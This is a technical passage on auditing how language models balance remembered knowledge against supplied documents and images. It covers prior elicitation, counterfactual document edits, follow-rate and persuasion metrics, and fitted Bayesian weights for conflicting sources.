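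Listing the options also changes the test. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models lean towards well-known options even when these are wrong. Labelling the options with letters has an effect too. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed SmolLM2-1.7B and tested whether it still preferred true answers to fabricated ones. After compression, accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they scored each answer separately, but fell by 13.6 points when they listed the same answers with letters.

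A system prompt can be present without the auditor knowing. The standard chat format for Llama 3.1 inserts a knowledge cutoff and a current date even if the user writes no system prompt. The date is evidence for a question about "last year's revenue".

Replacing the evidence with an unrelated document can also change the model's answers. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which irrelevant passages caused six models to stop giving otherwise correct answers in over 60% of cases. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) treats "no context" and "irrelevant context" as separate conditions in which an ideal system would give the same answer. An auditor can run both and compare the results to measure the effect of having any document at all. Without that comparison, the auditor could mistake this effect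 for an effect of the annual report's contents.

### Eliciting a whole distribution

Comparing two candidate answers is enough for the manufacturer's revenue, but some priors cover a continuous range. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use with people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it predicted 78, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 78, asked again in a fresh prompt, and continued for 12 rounds. They ran 100 such chains and took the final predictions as samples from the prior.

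The method works because each round is a step of Gibbs sampling. If h is the lifespan and d is the age shown, the model draws h from p(h | d), and the experimenter draws d from p(d | h). After enough rounds, the pairs follow the joint distribution p(d | h) × p(h), so the lifespans alone follow the prior, p(h), whatever the starting age.

This requires the model to sample from its posterior instead of always giving its best estimate. It also requires the experimenter's rule for generating data to match the one the model assumes. *PriorProbe* (2026), a study of how people read facial expressions, warns that a mismatch can bias the recovered prior. Zhu and Griffiths tested their results by using the recovered priors to predict GPT-4's other judgements about causes. The gains over a flat prior were modest, with correlations of 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 against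 0.72 for causes that prevent one.

A deeper problem is that the chains can suggest a prior the model doesn't have. When GPT-4 saw the outcome of 10 coin tosses and predicted the number of heads in the next 100, the chains piled up near 0% and 100% heads, as if it expected most coins to be completely biased. Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no prior could produce this pattern by simply scaling up what it sees, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The simulated tosses then wander until they happen to come out all heads or all tails, and after that they never change.

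Cui and Yu address this by starting chains from different points. If a chain samples a real prior, the distribution it settles on doesn't depend on where it started. Under the scaling rule, 30% of chains that start with 3 heads in 10 end at all heads, as do 70% of those that start with 7. GPT-4o-mini followed this pattern. Two Claude models and Llama-3.1-70B settled on the same distribution from every start, and the Claude models' priors centred on fair coins. For lifespans, the starting age had no lasting effect in any model they tested. The method can therefore work for one question and fail for another on the same model, so every use of it should include this check. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) extends the approach to models that process images, using choices between categories instead of numerical estimates.

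### Fame is a weak proxy for knowledge

Measuring a prior takes many queries, so researchers often estimate its strength from how often a person or place appears in training data or how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. These measures have some value. Jeripity Venkata found that once models had committed to an answer, they gave it up less readily for subjects with more page views. The number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, which is meant to indicate how unsettled the facts are, was not related to how readily models gave up their answers, or to page views.

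However, frequency does not predict reliance on memory in some models. Fouilhé and colleagues found the expected pattern, with more reliance on memory for more frequently mentioned countries, in 17 of 31 models. It disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models may have seen so much text that they know even rare facts well, or the word counts may not reflect their training data.

Some facts about a famous subject can also be obscure. Llama-3-70B recalled company revenue far better for 2017 than for 1995, a difference that a company's fame cannot explain. Recall also depends on the kind of fact. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked for facts without any conflicting statement, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters generally knew 85% or more of capitals and official languages. Yet the GPT-2 models, and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the book authors.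 When a prompt named a different author, these models rarely answered from memory, because they had no author to recall. An auditor who judged only by the books' fame would have wrongly concluded that the models were setting aside what they knew in favor of the evidence.

Counting how often the subject and the answer occur together is closer to what the auditor needs. Du and colleagues counted co-occurrences within 50 words and found a correlation of only −0.23 with susceptibility, their measure of how far contexts shift a model's answers. Such counts are useful for finding a varied set of questions, but the auditor still has to measure the prior with the closed-book test.

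### When the model reasons first

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may recall related facts or correct a first impression along the way. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the probability of the first token doesn't measure the final answer in such cases. Barua and colleagues compared models' token preferences with their choices after reasoning, and found that the two agreed in 75–82% of the cases where swapping the option letters left the choice unchanged. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs shift meaningfully during reasoning, and Li, Wu and colleagues found in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) that thinking changed a model's stated estimate.

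Reading the probability after one piece of reasoning isn't enough. If r is a possible line of reasoning, the prior for answer A is

P(A | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(A | question, r)

where the sum runs over every r. Suppose eight out of ten lines of reasoning lead to $4.2 billion and the other two to $4.7 billion, each with near certainty. Any one of them makes the model look sure, although the prior is only 4:1. Sampling complete runs and counting the final answers estimates the whole sum.

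Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers can have a large effect. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) used models to predict shoppers' behaviour. They read the probability of "yes" either immediately or after the model had written a few sentences of reasoning. The immediate reading ranked real outcomes better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 14.5 points. Most of these models had special training on retail data, so the immediate reading may not be better for other models. The researchers could not take the immediate reading from GPT-5.5 because its interface exposed neither token probabilities nor temperature.

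Researchers often switch readouts when they meet this limit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses token probabilities for models that don't reason and stated probabilities for those that do, so a difference between the two groups could come from the readout. An auditor should instead compare each model's answers with and without the document, under the same reasoning settings. The auditor must turn off web search and stored memories in the closed-book condition, or the model may fetch the annual report.

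### Choosing the questions

An item is usable if its prior is stable, meaning that the same answer is most likely under nearly every paraphrase and its probability varies little compared with the differences the audit is meant to detect. The auditor should choose items using one set of paraphrases and measure their priors again with another. The second measurement corrects for priors that looked strong in the first partly by chance.

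The set should include both weak and strong priors. Vankadaru and DuTell kept an item only if the model favored the expected answer without the image, which left 391 to 425 of 500 conflicts from their main source, depending on the model. This filter ensures a real conflict between the prior and the image. But with only strong priors, the auditor could not see how the influence of the evidence changes as the prior weakens.

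The set should also include questions that the model gets wrong. If the audit only pairs correct memories with false documents, a model that relies on its memory behaves like one that is good at spotting errors. Pairing firm false beliefs with accurate documents distinguishes the two. Shaier and colleagues call a fact "known" if the model answers correctly without context and "unknown" otherwise, but their "unknown" group mixes firm false beliefs with blind guesses.

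Invented entities provide a control with almost no prior. For each of 122 kinds of fact, Du and colleagues combined 50 real entities with 50 that GPT-4 had made up, and filtered out any invented names that occurred in the training data. An invented name can still hint at an answer. For example, the name Udo König suggests that the person's native language is German. The auditor should therefore run the closed-book test on invented entities too, instead of assuming their prior is zero.

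## Changing the evidence and measuring how far the answer moves

The closed-book test shows what a model would answer without the document. To measure the document's effect, the auditor changes it and asks the question again. The main options are to remove the document, replace it with irrelevant text, edit it to support a different answer, or degrade it in steps.

### Four ways to change a document

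Removing a document shows whether the model needed it, but not whether the model used it. Many tools that attribute answers to passages nevertheless delete a passage and treat the resulting drop in the answer's probability as the passage's contribution. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four such tools on models before and after further training on material that overlapped with the context. The training doesn't change how well a passage supports an answer, so the tools should have ranked the passages in the same order both times. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the before and after rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

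A low removal score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents. A low score is also poor evidence that the model answered from memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier applied to the models' internal activity attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when either memory or context would have been enough.

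When the auditor replaces the report with unrelated text, the replacement should be equally long, because extra text can greatly change the answers. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital city and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families it often lowered the share, by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral-3. A coherent passage of similar length that elaborated on the false statement made the false answer more probable in all 31 models.

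Irrelevant text can displace most of the answers a model would otherwise give from memory. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave models questions they could answer from memory, along with one unrelated passage. ChatGPT chose its memorized answer only 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72% of the time. Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer in 92.4% of cases.

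An auditor can edit a document to conflict with what the model remembers, for example by changing $4.2 billion to $4.7 billion. This edited document is called a counterfactual context. The auditor has to change every occurrence of the old figure, because a model that gives the old figure may have read it in a heading instead of recalling it. When Abbas and colleagues edited the text of passages but not their titles, the measured rate of answers from memory roughly doubled. They also excluded values that appeared in the question, because they could not edit them there. The auditor must also recompute any ratios that depend on the edited figure, as Du and Tang did.

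Degrading the evidence in steps shows how strong it must be to override the model's prior. Ernst and Banks did this by adding noise to a display. An auditor can make a scan harder to read or make the figure it contains less plausible. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took the second approach with 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and dates. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made changes to names that ranged from slight to comical.

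In one case, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation without being given a document, and it answered 20 mg. The reference answer was 30 mg. When given a document, GPT-4o adopted the document's value if it was 30 or 45 mg but kept its own answer if the value was 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the data, models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer.

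However, an absurd edit can produce an answer that matches neither the model's prior nor the edited document, even though the document clearly influenced it. GPT-4o first gave a man's birthplace as Kharkiv. When the document gave it as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol, which was correct. The parody name, or something else in the passage, had apparently led the model to the real one.

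### Follow rate and memorisation ratio

After an edit, let C be the number of answers that match the edited document, M the number that match the model's remembered answer, and O the number that match neither. Two summaries are common:

follow rate = C / (C + M + O)

memorisation ratio = M / (M + C)

The memorisation ratio leaves out answers that match neither the document nor the model's memory, so it can hide a large difference in how often models follow the document. A model with 60 answers from the document, 20 from memory and 20 others has a follow rate of 60% and a memorisation ratio of 25%. A model with 30 from the document, 10 from memory and 60 others has the same memorisation ratio but a follow rate of only 30%. The auditor should report all three counts.

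Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used the memorisation ratio to study T5, an early Google language model they had trained to answer questions from a passage. They replaced the answer in the passage with another name or number of the same type, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. When one edited passage said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917, the model still answered Germany. The model rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. On questions from its training set, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

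Two years later, Xie and colleagues reported that language models were highly receptive to contrary evidence. They asked each model for its answer and a supporting explanation, then had ChatGPT write a new passage arguing for a different answer. They kept a passage only if it clearly supported its answer. When models were given two passages that contradicted their memory and none that supported it, the memorisation ratio on questions about people, places and works was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

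Differences between the passages account for much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds, and the models resisted the passages with swapped names but usually followed the newly written ones. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer. For example, one edited passage called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. Longpre and colleagues had checked their edits by hand and judged 84% of the main type to be fluent, against 98% of the originals, but a grammatical sentence can still clash with the text around it.

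A model also apparently learns how much to rely on documents from how useful they were during training. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied more on memory if its training passages had often lacked the answer. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise found ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another for a system trained with several passages per question.

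Xie and colleagues also showed models one passage supporting their remembered answer and one opposing it. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 65.4% of the time, which they called confirmation bias. But two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a calibrated observer would also return to its prior. The effect of order is harder to justify. Llama2-7B's memorisation ratio was 33.3% with the supporting passage first and 82.8% with the opposing passage first.

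### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

To capture shifts too small to change the answer, Du and colleagues use a persuasion score. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's answers with and without a context. For a context c and a question q, it is

persuasion(c) = Σ P(a | c, q) × log₂ [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

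where the sum runs over every answer a. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over the contexts that the model might receive, weighted by how probable each context is. It belongs to the question, whereas a persuasion score belongs to one context for that question. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits.

Suppose there are three candidate revenue figures. The model receives the original report half the time, a version edited to show $4.7 billion a quarter of the time, and a version edited to show $3.9 billion the remaining quarter. All the probabilities are invented.

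| Context | How often | $4.2bn | $4.7bn | $3.9bn | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 50% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.28 bits |
| Edited to $4.7bn | 25% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.64 bits |
| Edited to $3.9bn | 25% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| Average | | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.46 bits |

For the report edited to $4.7 billion, the calculation is

0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.64

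The susceptibility is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 0.46 bits. If every context fully determined the answer, the susceptibility would be 1.5 bits, the total uncertainty in the average distribution. The contexts therefore remove about 31% of that uncertainty.

The baseline in this example is the average over contexts, as in Du and colleagues' definition, and it may differ from the closed-book answer. Suppose the closed-book probabilities were 80%, 10% and 10%. With those as the baseline, the original report would have a persuasion score of zero, and the average score over the three contexts would rise to 0.78 bits. An auditor should state which baseline the scores use.

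The persuasion score also doesn't show which way the answer moved. If the report edited to $4.7 billion had made the model favour $3.9 billion with 70% probability, the score would still be 0.64 bits. The auditor needs the follow rate as well, to see whether the model moved towards the answer the document supports.

Open questions are safer than yes-or-no questions for an audit that uses the persuasion score. Du and colleagues tested the score on Pythia-6.9b by checking whether contexts that led the model to give their answer scored higher than contexts that didn't. They scored significantly higher for 59% of the open questions, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", but for only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues suggest that single words may sway yes-or-no answers, for example if "not" in the context makes "No" more probable whatever the sentence means. Contexts that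 began with "Definitely" were also more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones.

### What decides which source wins

Recent experiments suggest that how far the answer moves depends on the strength of the memory, the plausibility of the document, whether the fact changes over time, and the instruction. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to disagree partly because they had tested three different situations, or regimes. In the first, the model sees a document; in the second, its own answer is also available; and in the third, the instruction determines which source it should use. He tested all three with one-sentence documents, such as a false claim about who directed a film. The table shows how often the model followed the document for obscure and famous subjects, divided by Wikipedia page views, and for all subjects when the model was instructed to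 use its own knowledge.

| Model | Document alone: obscure / famous | After the model has answered: obscure / famous | "Use your own knowledge": all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |

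When models saw only the document, fame made little difference to the follow rate, except for Llama. Memory may still have had an influence, because the follow rate doesn't measure a loss of confidence that leaves the answer unchanged. Fame mattered more once models had already given an answer, and the way that earlier answer was presented also mattered. GPT-5.5's follow rate stayed at 98% when the message containing the document also told it what it had said before, but was 84% when the earlier answer was a real turn in the conversation. Some of the resistance may therefore come from consistency with an earlier statement rather than from memory.

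Plausible false documents mislead models more than absurd ones do. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) chose 86 expert-level questions in health, economics and psychology that five recent models could reliably answer, then generated documents supporting the most tempting wrong answer to each. The models adopted these wrong answers more often than those in two older collections of conflicting documents, and were least likely to follow the collection whose claims openly contradicted the facts. They pointed out a conflict in only about a third of their responses, and did so least often in psychology, where the false documents misled them most. Testing a model with crude edits will therefore make it seem more resistant and more candid than it would be when given a convincing false document.

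Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that contexts persuaded models less about changeable facts than about fixed ones, even though a newer document could well be right about a fact that changes. Changeability also predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata's counts of Wikidata edits did not predict resistance, but most of his facts were stable ones about films and books. An auditor should test both changeable and fixed facts, because a follow rate measured on birthplaces may not hold for chief executives.

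Changing the instruction had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer on every item where they gave either that answer or the remembered one. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time. Even Gemini, which had almost always followed the document, could depart from it when instructed to.

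However, an instruction to ignore a document may fail if the document is plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) showed GPT-5.2 a passage but asked it to answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For example, if the model originally answered that a boulder carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. The plausible alternatives came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so when GPT-5.2 adopted one, it disobeyed the instruction but was not necessarily wrong.

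Results from invented conflicts may not carry over to ordinary use. Augenstein reports that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models resist a context, compared with tests on documents from real fact-checking. An audit should report the exact wording of the instruction, the type of document and the preceding conversation, since changing any of them can change the follow rate.

### Long answers

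A long answer can mix sources, so researchers usually split it into claims and classify each one. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models between 2 and 50 simple sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked for an account of its subject. They broke each response into single facts, then used a language-inference model to check whether the supplied text supported each one. They labelled supported facts contextual and the rest parametric, meaning from training. With 30 or more sentences of context, about two-thirds of the facts were contextual on average.

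This method can identify information that the model added to the context, but it can't show whether the model drew on memory for information the context also contains. If the context says that the Boeing 717 has two engines and the response adds that it carries up to 117 passengers, the passenger figure must have come from elsewhere, but the model could have remembered the two engines as well. Tao and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which the models' unaided answers overlapped heavily with the articles, so the contextual share is closer to an upper limit on what the models took from the text than to a measurement of it.

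The auditor changes one fact in the source, generates the answer again and finds the sentence in the new answer that contains that fact. For a summary of an annual report, the auditor might change revenue in one run and the number of employees in another. Changing everything at once would take fewer runs, but it might make the report look suspicious and affect how the model treats all of it.

Not every sentence contains a fact that the auditor can easily change, and the model may leave the fact out when it answers again. Abbas and colleagues edited dates and similar values in passages for questions that call for long explanations. Only 132 of 800 answers contained a suitable value, and the researchers could classify 89 of those, four of which came from memory. On a set of more factual questions, between 542 and 613 of 800 answers had a suitable value, depending on the model.

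Another approach keeps the original answer and compares how probable its words are with and without the source. In "Revenue reached $4.2 billion in 2017", only the figure distinguishes the original report from the edited one, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the difference. Abbas and colleagues scored such methods by how often they would rank a claim from memory above a claim from the passages, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing probabilities at the disputed token scored 0.79 on average, compared with about 0.7 for the whole sentence and between 0.54 and 0.67 for removing one passage at a time. Even the best of these methods mostly detects what the model already knew rather than what it used to answer.

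### Equal follow rates for different reasons

A follow rate depends on the strength of the model's prior, the strength of the evidence and the weight the model gives the evidence. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of questions correctly without a document, and Claude Opus answered 46.3%. When their own answer was wrong and the document was right, both followed the document about 90% of the time. But when their own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Claude Opus may have held its correct answers more firmly or found the altered values less credible, but we can't tell which from the follow rates.

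Conversely, two models that work differently can have the same follow rate. Suppose an audit of two invented models uses edited reports that each provide 5 bits of evidence for the new figure. Model A has a prior of 1 bit for the old figure but gives the reports a weight of 0.4. Model B has a prior of 4 bits for the old figure and gives the reports full weight. The auditor samples one answer per report at a temperature of 1, so each model's follow rate matches the probability it gives to the new figure.

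| | Prior for old figure | Weight on report | Shift towards new figure | Final preference for new figure | Follow rate | Follow rate with a second, independent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 bit | 0.4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 67% | 89% |
| Model B | 4 bits | 1 | 5 bits | 1 bit | 67% | 98% |

Model A has a weak prior for the old figure and gives the reports too little weight, whereas model B has a strong prior and weights the reports correctly. A closed-book test would show the difference in their priors, and a second report, also worth 5 bits, would move model B further than model A.

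Neither test would show why model A moves so little. It may get 5 bits of evidence from a report and then discount them, or it may read the report so poorly that it gets only 2 bits and gives those full weight. Its answers would be the same in either case, whether it sees one report or two. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to measure independently how much information the model can get from the report.

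## Fitting the weights given to prior and evidence

To separate the strength of evidence from the weight a model gives it, Barua and colleagues measured how far a text and a conflicting image each moved a model when presented alone. They then estimated the weights from how the model responded to both together.

### Four measurements and one equation

Suppose a user uploads a press summary that gives the manufacturer's 2017 revenue as $4.7 billion and a photograph of a chart that shows $4.2 billion. The auditor asks the model for the revenue four times: with neither source, with the text alone, with the image alone, and with both. Each time, the auditor records the log-odds of the text's figure against the chart's, so a positive value means the model assigns the text's figure a higher probability. Barua and colleagues use natural logarithms, so an increase of one unit multiplies the odds by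 about 2.7 and equals 1.44 bits.

Let T be the text and V the image, and let A and B be the answers they support. By Bayes' theorem, the preference with both sources is

log [P(A | T, V) / P(B | T, V)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(T, V | A) / P(T, V | B)]

The first term on the right is the prior. The other is the logarithm of the Bayes factor for the two sources together. If the text and the image are independent once we know the true answer, then P(T, V | A) = P(T | A) × P(V | A), and likewise for B. The logarithm then splits into one part for each source:

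joint preference = prior + text evidence + image evidence

The preference with the text alone is the prior plus the text evidence, so the auditor can subtract the prior to get the text evidence. Subtracting the prior from the preference with the image alone gives the image evidence.

If the model's preference is −2 with neither source, +1 with the text alone and −3.5 with the image alone, the text evidence is 1 − (−2) = 3 and the image evidence is −3.5 − (−2) = −1.5. With both sources, a calibrated model's preference should be −2 + 3 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it still answers $4.2 billion, at odds of about 1.6 to 1. Adding the two single-source preferences would count the prior twice and wrongly give −2.5.

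A real model may give a source more or less influence in combination than it had alone. Barua and colleagues therefore multiply each source's evidence by a weight:

joint preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

A calibrated observer gives both sources a weight of one. If the text weight is 1.4, the text contributes 4.2 instead of 3, and the joint preference becomes +0.7. The model now outputs $4.7 billion, at odds of two to one, although neither source has changed.

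The auditor can't tell from a single question whether the text weight is responsible. A model that gave both sources full weight but multiplied its prior by 0.4 would also end at +0.7, since −0.8 + 3 − 1.5 = 0.7. Telling these explanations apart requires many questions with evidence of varying strength.

### Testing the equation on conflicting text and images

Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 questions about scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. One paired a photograph of a skier on Fischer skis with text that gave the brand as Rossignol. They tested four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

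They degraded each source at six levels, replacing between none and all of the words in the text with random ones and blurring the image by increasing amounts. Combining the levels gave a 6 by 6 grid of conditions for every question. They estimated the weights separately for each model and type of image, using the 11 conditions along two edges of the grid, where at least one source was intact. They then predicted the models' preferences on new questions in the 25 interior conditions, where both sources were degraded. The equation could predict these preferences well only if the contributions of the two sources are additive.

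The table gives the R-squared of these predictions (the share of variation in preferences they account for) and the results for four rival rules.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever source gives the more confident answer | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with both weights fixed at one | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
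| Also let each source change the other's influence | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also fit a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A model that always followed the more confident source would also switch from the image to the text as the image got blurrier, so the switch alone doesn't show that a model combines its sources. That rule predicted the preferences much less well, which suggests that the weaker source still had some influence. Fixing the weights at one also made the predictions considerably worse. Letting the sources interact hardly helped, and a random forest, which can learn almost any pattern, raised R-squared by at most 0.015 when trained on the full grid. The equation fit Gemma3 worst, leaving about 30% of the variation unexplained.

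A weight should depend on the model and the kind of task, not on how the experimenters degraded the evidence. To check this, Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and rewrote the texts so that they stayed fluent but supported their answers less and less. For example, the Rossignol name went from "clearly visible" to "faintly visible", then to a few letters, and finally disappeared. They measured the new evidence but kept the old weights, much as perception researchers test whether a learned prior carries over to new evidence. The predictions were almost as good as with newly fitted weights, with R-squared at most 0.021 lower.

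The weights varied with the type of image. Qwen2.5-VL gave text 1.06 times as much weight as images for scanned documents and 1.45 times as much for everyday photographs.

### Following the text while giving the image more weight

With clean inputs, the text supplied on average between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, for every model and type of image. This makes sense because the text states its answer outright, while the model has to interpret the image. A model can therefore follow the text even if it gives the image more weight, as Qwen3.5 did. The table shows the calculation with Qwen3.5's average figures.

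| Type of image | Prior | Text weight × evidence | Image weight × evidence | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | +0.17 | 0.542 × 4.357 = 2.36 | 0.820 × −3.029 = −2.48 | +0.05 |
| Everyday photographs | −0.15 | 0.426 × 6.130 = 2.61 | 0.756 × −3.012 = −2.28 | +0.18 |
| Real-world scenes | −0.10 | 0.477 × 4.768 = 2.27 | 0.707 × −1.653 = −1.17 | +1.00 |

The image weight is about 1.5 to 1.8 times the text weight in every row. On real-world scenes, the model still leans clearly toward the text because it gets nearly three times as much evidence from the text as from the image. On scanned documents, the text and image contributions almost cancel, so small errors could reverse the predicted sign. Qwen3.5 actually leaned toward the image there.

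Gemma3 followed the text more than Qwen3.5 did, but it gave text and images roughly equal weight. Deng and colleagues (2025) had called the tendency to follow text "blind faith in text", but Barua and colleagues argue that much of it comes from stronger textual evidence. The cause affects which fix a developer should choose. If Qwen3.5 wrongly follows a caption over a photograph of a street, the weights suggest improving how well it reads photographs, since it already gives them more weight than text.

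Nearly all the fitted weights were below one, which suggests that the models gave each source less influence when both were present than when it appeared alone. Some of this may be an artefact of random measurement error, because the highest readings tend to be too high and the lowest too low, which makes the fitted line too flat. Averaging over questions before fitting reduces this error. It raised Qwen3.5's image weight on everyday photographs from 0.76 to 0.94, but its text weight only from 0.43 to 0.55. The ratio between the weights was stable for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, but fell from 1.44 to 1.09 for Qwen2.5-VL on real-world scenes. An auditor who finds a modest bias towards one source should check whether it remains after averaging.

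The main equation gives the prior a weight of one. When Barua and colleagues estimated this weight too, it was between 1.01 and 1.19 for three of the models, but between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5. At Qwen3.5's weights, a prior of −2 would count as only about −1.1 to −1.3.

This is weak evidence about how Qwen3.5 treats what it remembers, because the researchers varied the text and images but did not vary the priors independently. The priors were also small. A question such as "What is the invoice number?" gives a model little reason to expect one number over another. Qwen3.5's priors had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.1, whereas the clean texts supplied 4.4 to 6.1 units of evidence on average. The model may have a strong memory of the manufacturer's revenue, and the auditor wants to know how much weight it gives that memory. Barua and colleagues suggest testing their equation on conflicts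 between a model's prior knowledge and its input.

### Why a single source is not enough

Often there is only one document. The auditor then has two measurements, the preference without the annual report and the preference with it, and the equation becomes

preference with the report = prior + (weight × evidence)

If the auditor measures the evidence by subtracting the prior from the model's preference with the report, the fitted weight on the evidence is always one, even for a model that ignores half of what it reads. If a report moves one model by 2 bits and another by 5, both appear to give it full weight.

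The remedy, as in perception experiments, is to determine one of the quantities independently. In simulations of human perception, *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found that fixing the sensory noise at its true value made estimates of the prior's uncertainty considerably more accurate.

Adding a second source solves part of the problem. The auditor can measure the strength of each source's evidence when it appears alone, then fit its weight when both appear together. But these weights show only whether a source gains or loses influence when the other is present. Suppose a model halves the strength of all evidence, whether it has one source or two. A text and an image that should move it by 6 and −3 units move it by 3 and −1.5 when each appears alone, and by 1.5 when they appear together. Because 1.5 is the sum of the separate effects, both fitted weights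 are one, even though the model gives the evidence half the weight it should. To detect this fault, the auditor needs evidence whose strength is known independently of the model.

### Evidence of known strength

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and the auditor tells the model that a source is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong answers. The source says A. If A is true, it would say so with probability 0.8. If some other answer B is true, it would say A with probability 0.2/9, or about 0.022. The Bayes factor for A over B is therefore

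0.8 / (0.2/9) = 36

and its natural logarithm is 3.58. For a source with accuracy r and a question with n options, the general formula is

evidence = log [r / (1 − r)] + log (n − 1)

This formula comes from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026). For the same accuracy, the Bayes factor is smaller when there are fewer options, because a wrong source is then more likely to name A by chance. At 80% accuracy, the Bayes factor is 12 with four options and 4 with two. A source as accurate as a random guess has a Bayes factor of 1, so it provides no evidence.

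A model that assigns equal prior probability to the ten answers should be 80% confident in A after receiving the source's answer. But suppose its prior log-odds for A over B are −4, which makes B about 55 times as probable as A. Adding 3.58 for the source's evidence gives −0.42, so the model should still favor B, at odds of about 1.5 to 1.

A model can be right to reject a source that is correct four times out of five. If the model's prior is accurate, then among 5,600 questions like this one, B is true in 5,500 and A in 100, assuming for simplicity that the answer is always A or B. The source gives A in 80 of the 100 cases where A is true, and in 122 (about 2.2%) of the 5,500 cases where B is true. So when the source gives A, B is still the better answer. A model that switches to A has given the source too much weight or its own prior too little.

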